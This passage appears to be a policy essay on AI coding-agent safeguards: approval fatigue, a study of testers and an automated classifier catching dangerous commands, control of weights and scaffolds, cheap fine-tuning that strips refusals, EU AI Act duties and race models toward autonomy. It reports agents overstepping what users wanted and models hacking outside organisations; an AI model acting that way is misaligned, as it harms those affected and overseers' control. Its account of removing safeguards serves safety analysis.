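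Developers who knew about the risks didn't review more carefully either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy use could otherwise have explained it, because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly.

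Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, put similar questions to 107 software practitioners. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. Both surveys relied on volunteers' own accounts, which probably overstate how careful they are.

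This loss of attention under repeated requests is known as approval fatigue, but even an attentive user would struggle to judge some prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, with auto-approval involved in 80 and uninformative prompts in 31. For example, a request to run a Python set-up script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. The reports can't show how risky each practice is, because nobody knows how many sessions with the same settings caused no damage.

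Other agents' approval prompts can be even less informative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites ChatGPT Actions and Manus, which could ask "Allow this action?" with no further context. Devin, a coding agent, instead asked the user to approve a whole plan. This interrupts her less often and gives her more to assess, but she has to trust that the agent will follow the plan.

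### The study of 1,053 testers

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

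The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated classifier stopped 937 of them (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. Both allowed the remaining 110.

The testers' performance also worsened during a session. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat, so fatigue mattered. Limiting people to a handful of these prompts might raise the rate from 5% to 17%, but that would still be a very weak safeguard, because about 83% of dangerous commands would get through.

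The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers at work, because the code wasn't theirs and they wouldn't have had to repair any damage. They may also have assumed that a test environment was safe. Both would make the 13.6% too low. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and people might miss a larger share of ambiguous ones. The study is strong evidence that approval can fail badly, but weaker evidence of how often it does in ordinary use.

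An independent experiment produced a very different figure. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. People asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. When a model screened the actions and passed doubtful ones to the person, the figure was 53.9%.

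Yan's third group wrote their own rules in advance and blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They mostly set the rules to "ask", then approved two thirds of the excessive actions the assistant asked about.

Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were excessive, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. Those differences could explain much of the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%, but so could differences in the participants and actions. Some of Yan's participants may also have read the request to buy travel insurance and decided they wanted it. Still, the comparison shows that 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on human attention, and that clearer or rarer prompts might work better.

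### What the automated check misses

The tester study helps explain why people turn prompts off. At its rates, 86 of every 100 dangerous commands would get through with manual approval, 100 in bypass mode and 11 in auto mode. The capability lost by defecting, k, includes the user's ability to catch dangerous commands. If she would have caught only 14 in 100, k is small, and saving even a little time can make bypass mode seem worthwhile.

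A careful reviewer who would catch 95 of the 100 commands would let five through when checking by hand, while auto mode would let 11 through. Auto mode is safer only for people who would catch fewer than 89%.

The classifier may also perform worse on harder cases. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a staff member wanted, and it missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a set of changes without meaning that it could overwrite the project's shared history. A user who reads the approval prompt knows what she meant, which is an advantage that a better classifier can't easily match.

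Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own mode, and those working on sensitive systems might have preferred manual approval. The flagging could also distort the comparison. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower there even if auto mode were no safer.

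### What the prompts cost

Anthropic says that auto-mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. If a programmer ships 100 pull requests with approval prompts and would ship 125 without them, the prompts reduce her output by 20%.

Answering prompts is unlikely to account for all of the 25%. In the earlier example, a programmer spent 33 minutes a day answering 200 prompts at 10 seconds each. Ten seconds is a reasonable guess, because Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision when they approved everything. But 33 minutes is only 7% of an eight-hour day, and saving that time would raise output by about 7.5%. The rest would have to come from eliminating waits for approval while nobody is at the keyboard, from letting tasks run overnight, or from differences between the people who use each mode.

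Those differences could be large. Developers chose whether to use auto mode, and those with many well-defined tasks have more reason to choose it and would submit more pull requests anyway. But if the comparison included people in bypass mode, who see almost no prompts, it would understate how much the prompts slow down everyone else. The true effect is hard to know without randomly assigning developers to the two modes, but 20% is more likely to be too high than too low.

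Somebody also has to review the pull requests, and 69% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. If each of the 25 extra pull requests took a colleague half an hour to review, the team would spend 12.5 hours reviewing them. Some of the code may not be worth having, since 65% of the developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain. A better test would count the changes still in use months later and account for the time spent reviewing and repairing them.

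### Erosion or improvement?

One could conclude that users gradually made the approval prompts ineffective, until Anthropic dropped them. By summer 2026, a quarter of sessions started with the prompts off, and users were approving most of the prompts that still appeared. Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, told Anthropic that it adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

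The purpose of auto mode also widened. Anthropic introduced it as a safer alternative for people who were skipping permissions, and its engineers wrote that it was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". A few months later, it became the default for people who had never skipped permissions. Users who had already chosen another default, including bypass mode, kept that setting unless they agreed to switch. The change therefore mainly affected people who still saw permission prompts, some of whom were presumably reading them.

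But the manual approval that Anthropic dropped took up a lot of users' time and was probably a weak safeguard for most people. If the tester study is even roughly right, the automated check stops far more dangerous commands and takes almost none of the user's time. Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow rules, so a user who had let every Python script run unseen regains some protection. An agent that runs for longer will attempt more dangerous commands, but at the study's rates it would have to attempt nearly eight times as many before auto mode let through as many as manual approval does.

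For routine commands and typical users, the evidence suggests that the classifier is a better safeguard than the human approval it replaced, although approval was so weak partly because users were impatient. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic benefits commercially when Claude works for longer without stopping, and nobody independent has repeated the tester study. The classifier also creates a new kind of risk, because a blind spot could make it miss the same command in every session that uses it, whereas inattentive people miss different commands on different days.

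The case for dropping human approval is much weaker where a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems customers depend on), and 65% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Claude Code users can write a rule that forces a prompt for chosen actions, even in auto mode. A programmer who sees three such prompts a day is much more likely to read them than one who sees 200, especially if each prompt describes what the action will do.

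## Who pays, who can defect and what can bind them

When the programmer turns off the coding assistant's approval prompts, she gets fewer interruptions and her employer gets more of her time. If the assistant then leaks customer data, the customers bear much of the harm, although they gained nothing from the change and had no say in it.

Five parties can affect a safety measure: the developer, the deployer, the user, a hosting company that runs the model or stores its weights for download, and someone with a private copy of open weights, who can fill all the other roles alone. Third parties, such as customers whose data leaks, have no control over the measure. One company can also have several roles. Anthropic, for example, develops Claude, builds Claude Code with it, and sells access to Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

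### Who pays and who gains

| Cost | Who pays first | Who pays in the end | Who gains from dropping the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development tax | Developer | Its customers through higher prices, or its investors | Developer, but only before training |
| Time-to-deployment tax | Developer, in lost sales | Developer, and customers who wait | Developer, but only before release |
| Performance tax | Whoever pays for the computing | The deployer, or its customers if it can raise prices | Deployer or holder of open weights |
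| Refusals of legitimate requests | User | User and her employer | User and her employer |
| Approval of each action | User, in attention | Her employer, in wages and delay | User and her employer |

Who initially pays the performance tax depends on how the developer charges. Suppose a safer model needs 10% more computing for the same work. A customer charged by the amount of text processed pays for the extra 10%, but under a flat monthly subscription the developer absorbs the cost. A hosting company that rents out chips may earn more from the less efficient model, so it has little reason to want the tax removed.

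Third parties don't appear in the table because their losses come from the absence of safety measures. Those losses are also left out of the condition under which defection is worthwhile, V > r + k + p, because p counts only the losses that the defector expects to bear. In the earlier example, approving actions cost $7,300 of a programmer's time each year, and a 1% annual chance of a $730,000 accident was enough to cancel the gain from stopping.

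Suppose that the firm would bear $100,000 of that accident and its customers the other $630,000. The firm's expected loss is then $1,000 a year, so it gains $6,300 a year by deleting the approval step, if the programmer would have caught no other errors. Its customers lose an average of $6,300 a year. The firm's expected annual loss is p = q × s × H, where q is the annual probability of the accident, H is the total harm and s is the share the firm pays, here about 14%. Liability law can make deleting the step unprofitable by raising s, but it doesn't make the step any harder to delete.

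### Who controls the weights and the scaffold

The table covers four common arrangements. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's servers.

| Arrangement | Who can change the weights | Who can change the scaffold | Who would notice | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed product run by the developer | Developer | Developer, and users where it offers settings | Developer, and outsiders who test the product | Developer or a regulator |
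| API with the customer's own scaffold | Developer | Customer | Customer, while the developer sees only the requests | Customer, or the developer by withdrawing access |
| Hosted fine-tuning service | Developer, and the customer indirectly through training data | Customer | Developer, if it tests the altered copy | Developer, by deleting the copy |
| Downloaded open weights | Holder | Holder | Perhaps nobody, unless the holder publishes the result | Holder, or a regulator that finds out |

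The coding assistant runs through an API, so the developer controls the refusals and the firm controls the approval step. While the weights stay on the developer's servers, most of the safeguards outsiders can remove are in the scaffold, so whoever controls the scaffold largely decides how autonomous the system is. Someone who downloads the weights can remove both the refusals and the approval step in an afternoon without anyone else knowing.

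Some products divide control between the developer and the user. Anthropic writes Claude Code's scaffold, but the program can run on users' own computers, and they can choose how often it needs their approval. Users can therefore relax an architectural restriction even though they can't change the model's weights.

Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that developers who publish the weights of the strongest models give up every means of control after release, including limiting requests, cutting off customers and updating safeguards. An evaluation of the original model also reveals little about copies that others have retrained, merged with other models or put into agents.

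Retraining a model requires its weights, but putting it into an agent doesn't. An API customer can build an agent too, and the developer's tests of the model reveal as little about that customer's scaffold as about one built by someone who has the weights.

### A provider that sells only predictions

A company could host a pure predictor similar to Scientist AI and sell its probability estimates through an API, without any tools or action loop. A customer could then add the loop and use it to repair a program in 100 steps, with the predictor rating 20 possible edits at each step. The customer would have built an agent from 2,000 probability estimates, even though the company controlled the weights throughout.

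The company might recognise the pattern, because the 20 questions in each batch share a background, each has a different proposed action, and the next batch includes the result. But a hospital that compared 20 treatments after each test result would send similar questions, with a doctor making every decision. The two customers differ in what happens after the answers leave the company's servers.

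A limit of 100 questions a day would spread the customer's 2,000 questions over 20 days. It would slow the hospital just as much, and the customer might get around it by opening more accounts. The company could also forbid action loops in its contract, but it would still have to find out who was running them.

Hosting does give the company some power over the agent. The company can refuse to answer harmful questions, and the agent stops working if the company closes the account and the customer has no other predictor. The customer also can't train the predictor on the results of the agent's actions, and the predictor might need that training to become a competent agent.

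The customer could try to get around this through distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* places distillation at the far end of a range of ways to customise a model, starting with writing better prompts. A customer that distilled the predictor would own the smaller model's weights and could train them however it liked, though it is hard to say how much of the predictor's ability the smaller model would keep. Even without distillation, the company can use its control of the weights to preserve the predictor's refusals, but not to keep the customer's system non-agentic.

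### What a provider can enforce

Checks that run on the provider's servers are the hardest for a customer to remove. For example, when Claude retrieves outside content in auto mode, an automated check on Anthropic's servers looks for prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in a web page or file to take control of an agent that reads it. If the check finds any, it adds a warning to what Claude receives.

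A check on the server can only use information that reaches the server. It can detect a dangerous request or a suspicious file, but it can't determine whether anyone read the approval prompt in a customer's own scaffold before clicking.

Fine-tuning services are harder to protect because the customer is paying to change the model. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief on the work of Qi and colleagues, reports that their attack on a hosted model cost less than $0.20. It concludes that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models much closer to those of open ones. Toh and Jain partly disagree, because a provider can detect this kind of attack and revoke the customer's access.

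The brief makes a good case that removal can be just as cheap on a hosted service, at least for models of that generation. But the altered copy stays on the provider's servers, so the customer can't publish it for thousands of others to download, and the provider can delete it. Toh and Jain are too optimistic about detection if a provider only inspects the training data, because data that weakens refusals can get past screening. The provider would do better to test both the altered copy and the original with harmful requests, and withhold the copy if it refuses far fewer of them. This would also catch customers who had weakened the refusals by accident.

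A provider's most drastic response is to withdraw access, but the threat is weaker the more easily the customer can switch providers. If the firm could switch to an equally good model for $5,000, and had a 10% chance of losing access for removing an approval step, the threat would add only $500 to p. The provider may also be reluctant to withdraw access, because an agent that never waits for approval does more work, which earns more for a provider that charges by usage. Providers have much stronger reasons to cut off a customer whose misuse could embarrass them or put them in legal trouble.

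Toh and Jain propose that regulators decide who may use which systems, with three tiers of access running from open models for learning to tightly controlled frontier systems. Regulators would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of errors in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The highest rating would determine the tier. An agent that acts for long periods with delegated authority would move towards the strictest tier even if its capability alone didn't justify that.

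This makes sense for finished agents but is harder to apply to models sold through an API, because the customer sets the level of autonomy after buying access. A regulator would have to either rate every customer's finished system or assume the most autonomous scaffold anyone might build. Under that assumption, a useful predictor could be placed in the strictest tier because of software most of its customers never write.

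### What a deployer can enforce

The firm has more control over the programmer than the developer does, because it manages her accounts and often her computer. An administrator of Claude Code can set the mode that everyone's sessions start in, or disable auto mode. Administrators can also use these settings to loosen restrictions, as Garner Health did when it made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

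Administrators can also add "hard deny" rules, which block an action in auto mode even if the user asks for it. Sending code or secrets outside the company is blocked this way by default. But these rules restrain the agent more than the user, who, as Anthropic explains, can leave auto mode or run the command herself.

A deployer can make a restriction harder to avoid by putting it somewhere the user doesn't control. For example, a firm could set its code repository to reject a programmer's changes to the live product until a colleague approves them. Even if she bypassed every permission prompt on her own computer or switched to another coding agent, her changes would still need that approval.

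Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish a checkpoint, which always pauses the work at a chosen step, from an escalation, in which the agent decides that it needs help. A fixed checkpoint is easier to audit because the firm knows where each review should have happened. They also describe an agent that creates a pending case note for an official to review before submission. The official then has something specific to check, and if the agent has no login for final submissions, the official can't have it submit the note alone.

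None of this binds the firm itself. Its managers can remove the repository rule as easily as they introduced it, so only outside pressure can make them keep it.

### Contracts between developers and deployers

The developer could supply some of that pressure through a contract requiring the firm to keep human approval for high-stakes actions, record who approved what, and allow an audit. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) recommends using contracts to settle who is responsible for a modified model, because the law often leaves this unclear. But companies also use contracts to avoid responsibility. Hacker and Holweg expect firms to arrange their roles and agreements to avoid counting as providers, who have the heaviest duties under EU law, and they consider this reasonable.

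Contracts only weakly protect people who aren't party to them. If a firm's customers have their data leaked, they usually can't enforce the firm's agreement with the developer. A licence for open weights may forbid removing the model's refusals, but the developer can't easily enforce it against an anonymous person who removes them at home.

When harm occurs, the parties need a way to tell whose change caused it. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping the original model so that investigators can compare its outputs with those of the modified version. If the original answers two of 100 harmful requests and the modified version answers 90, the modification is very probably the cause. Investigators could test a scaffold the same way by running the unchanged model with and without the approval step.

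The comparison identifies the change that caused the harm, but it can understate the developer's responsibility. An open-weight model whose refusals are easy to remove will always look safe in its original form, even though its developer could have predicted that someone would remove them.

Hacker and Holweg argue for a better principle, that duties should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. They apply it to developers, because one company can then act at the source instead of a thousand acting downstream. For open weights, no known defence reliably preserves the refusals, so the developer's most effective precaution is to decide carefully whether to publish. For the approval step, the duty should fall on the firm under the same principle, because it wrote the code and can put the check out of its programmers' reach.

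### What the EU requires of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act assigns different duties to providers and deployers. Roughly, a provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market, while a deployer uses a system in its professional activities. The Act's definition of a deployer, as quoted by the German technology association VDE, excludes personal use.

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a developer that supplies a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, is the provider of that model. A firm that builds the model into a system and markets the system or puts it into service may be the provider of that system. The customer who turned a predictor into an agent could therefore be a system provider, but Hacker and Holweg explain that this brings only basic duties, such as transparency and staff training, unless the system counts as "high-risk".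 A firm that deletes the approval step from an ordinary coding assistant would probably not breach the Act.

High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it.

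A deployer that deletes the approval step breaks the provider's instructions if they call for a person to approve each action. It is harder to judge whether a deployer is complying when its reviewers approve actions without reading them. A reviewer who faces 200 prompts a day arguably lacks the "necessary support", but Article 26 doesn't specify how many errors a reviewer must catch. Logs that record timing could help, since someone who approves a long command within half a second almost certainly hasn't read it.

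Deployers don't have to meet these duties yet. In 2026, the European Union postponed them from the original date of 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

High-risk systems already on the market also get a grace period. A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling others of the same type without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. Deleting an approval step might count as such a change, which would discourage the provider from doing it. But a major safety improvement might count too, so the rule could also discourage providers from adding restrictions.

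A company can become the provider of an AI system without building anything. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a personnel department that uses ChatGPT to screen a few job candidates. By giving the system a high-risk purpose, the company becomes its provider, even if employees check every result by hand.

According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a change of this kind may also require the original provider to help the new one comply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* describes an obligation that doesn't apply if the original provider expressly prohibited anyone from turning the system into a high-risk one. A developer may therefore be able to avoid some responsibility by adding a sentence to its terms.

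Supervision is also divided between the Commission and national authorities. The Commission oversees general-purpose models and usually the systems built on them by the same company or group. National authorities supervise most other deployers. If the coding assistant's developer sold it as a finished product, one authority could examine both the refusals and the approval step. If the firm built its own scaffold, the Commission would be responsible for the model and a national authority for how the firm uses it.

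### Whether a cheap fine-tune makes someone a provider

In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission says that someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model should become the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks that come with the most capable models. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

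A cheap fine-tune falls far below this threshold. The Commission notes that training compute is typically proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data. If someone trains all of a model's weights further, the number of weights cancels out, so only the amounts of data matter. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 5 trillion tokens. A fine-tune on 30 million tokens uses 0.0002% of the original compute and would have to be about 167,000 times larger to reach the threshold. Editing the weights directly, without training, may use no training compute at all.

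If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. If $200 buys 100 hours on a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it pays for 1.44 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/230 of the lower threshold.

The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test for treating the modifier as a provider. Its *General FAQ* presents this as an advantage, because most developers can build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. Developers who do meet the test have to document only their own changes and new data, but anyone who becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk.

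Compute is a reasonable proxy for new capabilities, since teaching a model a lot usually takes a lot of training, but a poor one for the loss of refusals, which hardly changes what a model knows. The compute threshold might cover someone who used large amounts of compute to train a predictor into a competent agent. Someone who only wrote a scaffold for the predictor would not have modified the model at all.

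Hacker and Holweg describe the resulting gap. Suppose an organisation fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech and releases it as a chatbot. If the organisation doesn't count as the model's provider, it doesn't have to assess or reduce the systemic risks. The original developer isn't responsible for a change it didn't make, and the deployers' duties in Article 26 don't apply because a chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system. Hacker and Holweg therefore argue that at least some people who fine-tune models must count as providers. The one-third test leaves most of the gap open because this kind of fine-tuning needs very little compute.

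A stricter reading is possible. The compute figure is only an indication, and a model that has lost its refusals could pose a significantly different systemic risk. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and it tells modifiers in the FAQ that they become providers specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute.

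These rules are even harder to apply to private individuals. Someone who strips the refusals from a model for personal use is not a deployer. Uploading the result counts as placing it on the market only if they do it in the course of a commercial activity, though this can include giving it away. A hobbyist could therefore create a popular uncensored model without having any duties under the rules, although other laws may apply to what people do with it.

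The Act has more influence over the developers of the original models. A developer can't avoid the rules on systemic risk by pointing to its safety training, because the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption. The rules also cover open-source models with systemic risk, so a developer has to consider those risks when it publishes the weights. For hosted fine-tuning, the Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or the customer made the modification. If it decides the provider did, the provider has another reason to test altered copies.

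The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. But CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies, and expects to use formal powers when those discussions fall short. This may help cooperative companies comply, but it also lowers the expected penalty for a company that waits until the office forces it to act.

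Lawmakers can require a safeguard directly, so that the rule applies however little computing it takes to remove the safeguard. From 2 December 2026, the EU will prohibit AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers of systems not intended to create such material must still take reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. A provider that dropped those measures could be in breach.

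Hacker and Holweg propose a broader solution that combines a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the modification creates new risks or worsens existing ones. Removing a model's refusals could then count as a substantial modification even if it took only 0.0002% of the original compute. They would apply the same test to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. Anyone who became the provider of a modified model would then also become its manufacturer and might have to pay for harm caused by defects. In the accident example, this would raise s for whoever made the change.

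The assessment would be harder to apply than a compute threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, so a small firm that trained a model on its own documents might become a provider and manufacturer without knowing it. Hacker and Holweg would give small firms simpler ways to comply but not exempt them from liability. A standard test of refusals before and after fine-tuning would at least let such a firm find out whether its status had changed, and the company selling the fine-tuning service could run the test for every customer.

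## How easy defection creates pressure toward autonomy

If one software company deletes the approval step from its coding assistant, programmers who dislike waiting may switch to it from assistants that still ask. Its rivals can win them back by deleting their own approval steps, even if every company would have preferred that they all keep them. The argument that easy defection pushes a whole market towards autonomous systems has four premises:

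1. More autonomy makes an AI system more useful.
2. Buyers reward the more useful system.
3. Restrictions on autonomy are cheap to drop.
4. A firm that drops them bears little of the resulting harm.

If all four premises hold, firms drop their restrictions, and those that keep them lose business. The third is well supported, since a deployer can delete an approval step in minutes. The fourth depends on liability law, but customers and other outsiders often bear much of the harm. The first two need more evidence.

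### Why autonomy is useful

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen compares "tool AIs", which give people information to act on, with "agent AIs", which take actions themselves. A navigation app that suggests a route is a tool, while a self-driving car is an agent. He argues that agents will beat tools commercially because the people who check a tool's work become the slowest part of the process.

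His reasoning uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process speeds up when only part of it improves. If people account for a share h of the total time and the software becomes g times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/g)

This can't exceed 1/h, however large g gets. Gwern's example is a trading system in which human checks take half the time for each decision, so better software can at most double its speed.

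The law implies that requiring approval reduces output more as models improve. In the earlier example, the coding assistant took ten minutes to repair a fault by itself and 40 with approval. A model that works ten times as fast would need one minute by itself but still 31 with approval. If each model repairs one fault at a time for eight hours, approval cuts the old model's output from 48 repairs to 12, and the new model's from 480 to about 15.

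The programmer could reduce this loss by running several assistants at once, so that one works while another waits. Her attention would then be the limit, since at three minutes per repair she could approve at most 160 in eight hours.

Human involvement can also start to make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among the program's suggestions, and from around 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. Chess is a favourable case for autonomy because its rules are fixed and winning is precisely defined. In programming, by contrast, a programmer still knows things about what her firm wants that no coding assistant can infer from the code.

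Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to look up, which data to learn from and how long to think. He reasons that an agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool if it has enough data to learn when not to act. Recent experience suggests that this condition is hard to meet. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* lists incidents from 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta hacked outside organisations, several during security tests.

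He concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". That is a fair claim about the direction of the pressure, but not about its strength. Anthropic's figure of 25% more code changes with automatic approval is one of the few attempts to measure that strength, and it is probably too high.

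### What buyers reward

Jan Leike makes the market argument in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. If several companies have similar models and safety measures make one of the models perform worse, customers who need the lost performance have a reason to switch. Switching is especially easy for customers who use a model through an API, since they may only have to point their software at another company's servers.

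Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with cautious safety measures that hindered some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. Leike warns that this is only a correlation, because the products also differed in other ways. Stable Diffusion, for instance, was free to download.

The DALL·E 2 example is even weaker evidence about autonomy, because the restrictions concerned which pictures the model would make. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book on AI risk, only asserts that developers make AI more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Claude Code usage is better evidence, because users had turned off the approval prompts in a quarter of sessions before Anthropic changed the default.

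A user who can turn off approval prompts has little reason to change products. A company can therefore keep approval as its default and still serve impatient customers, as Anthropic did until August 2026. Competition should put much more pressure on restrictions that users can't turn off, such as the lack of an action loop or an approval step that an administrator enforces.

### A game with two firms

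A hypothetical game shows when the pressure is strong enough to change what firms do. Firms A and B sell similar coding assistants and equally split a market worth 100 a year. Both require approval for each action. If only one drops the requirement, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both drop it, they return to 50 each.

Dropping the requirement costs a firm c in expected liability and r in removal price. With c + r = 5, the results are:

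| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | A 50, B 50 | A 40, B 55 |
| **A drops approval** | A 55, B 40 | A 45, B 45 |

If B keeps approval, A earns 55 by dropping it and 50 by keeping it. If B drops approval, A earns 45 by dropping it too and 40 by keeping it. A therefore gains 5 by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both defect and earn 45 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had kept approval.

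A firm gains 10 − (c + r) from defecting whether or not its rival defects, so keeping approval is better once c + r exceeds 10. At c + r = 11, a lone defector earns 49 instead of 50, and a firm that follows its rival earns 39 instead of 40. This is the earlier condition for profitable defection, with V = 10, c replacing the penalty p, and no loss of capability.

The cost of removing a safety measure, r, is usually paid once, while the other costs of defecting, c, recur every year. Suppose defecting brings a firm 10 a year, c is 4 and r is 7. The firm loses 1 in the first year and gains 6 in every later year, so it defects if it plans even two years ahead. Laws that raise c above 10 would deter it by making defection a loss every year.

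The result also depends on the market staying the same size. If autonomous assistants are so useful that the market grows to 120 when both firms drop approval, each earns 60 − 5 = 55, more than the original 50. The firms would then oppose a rule to bring approval back, even if outsiders bear more harm than before.

Firms in a real market also choose repeatedly. If A knows that B would respond to a defection by dropping approval for good, and the cost of 5 recurs yearly, A gains 5 in the first year and loses 5 in every year after that, so a patient firm would keep approval. This works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. B can install A's assistant and check whether it asks for approval by default, but can't see whether A skipped safety work before training its next model.

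### The race to build powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model in which n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

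Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, because the project succeeds with probability s and a rival's success would have been worth e less. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and loss balance when

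s × e/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

If µ/(en) is 1 or more, the teams choose total safety. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners, so teams gain less from taking risks.

With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity to 0.5, both choose total safety.

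The race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities. With two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team knows only its own capability or everyone's. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity e, up to a maximum of 1, so a team that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

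This is consistent with the repeated two-firm game, where observing a rival helps firms show restraint, because the two cases involve different information. A team hurries when it knows a rival is close behind, but in the repeated game, a firm that knows its rival has kept its safety measures has a reason to keep its own.

The race model also doesn't have to assume that firms escape most of the harm. A team that causes a disaster gets 0, the worst result in the model, and it still cuts safety because it doesn't want a rival to win. If the stakes are that high, liability law may do less to prevent this than the two-firm game suggests.

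The assumption that the winner takes everything suits a race for an extremely powerful AI much better than the market for coding assistants, where the second-best product can still sell. Teams in the model also choose their safety levels independently, and no government can require a minimum. The model's chances of disaster are illustrations rather than forecasts, but its finding that close rivals take more risks is plausible well beyond this model.

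### Who wants the measure gone

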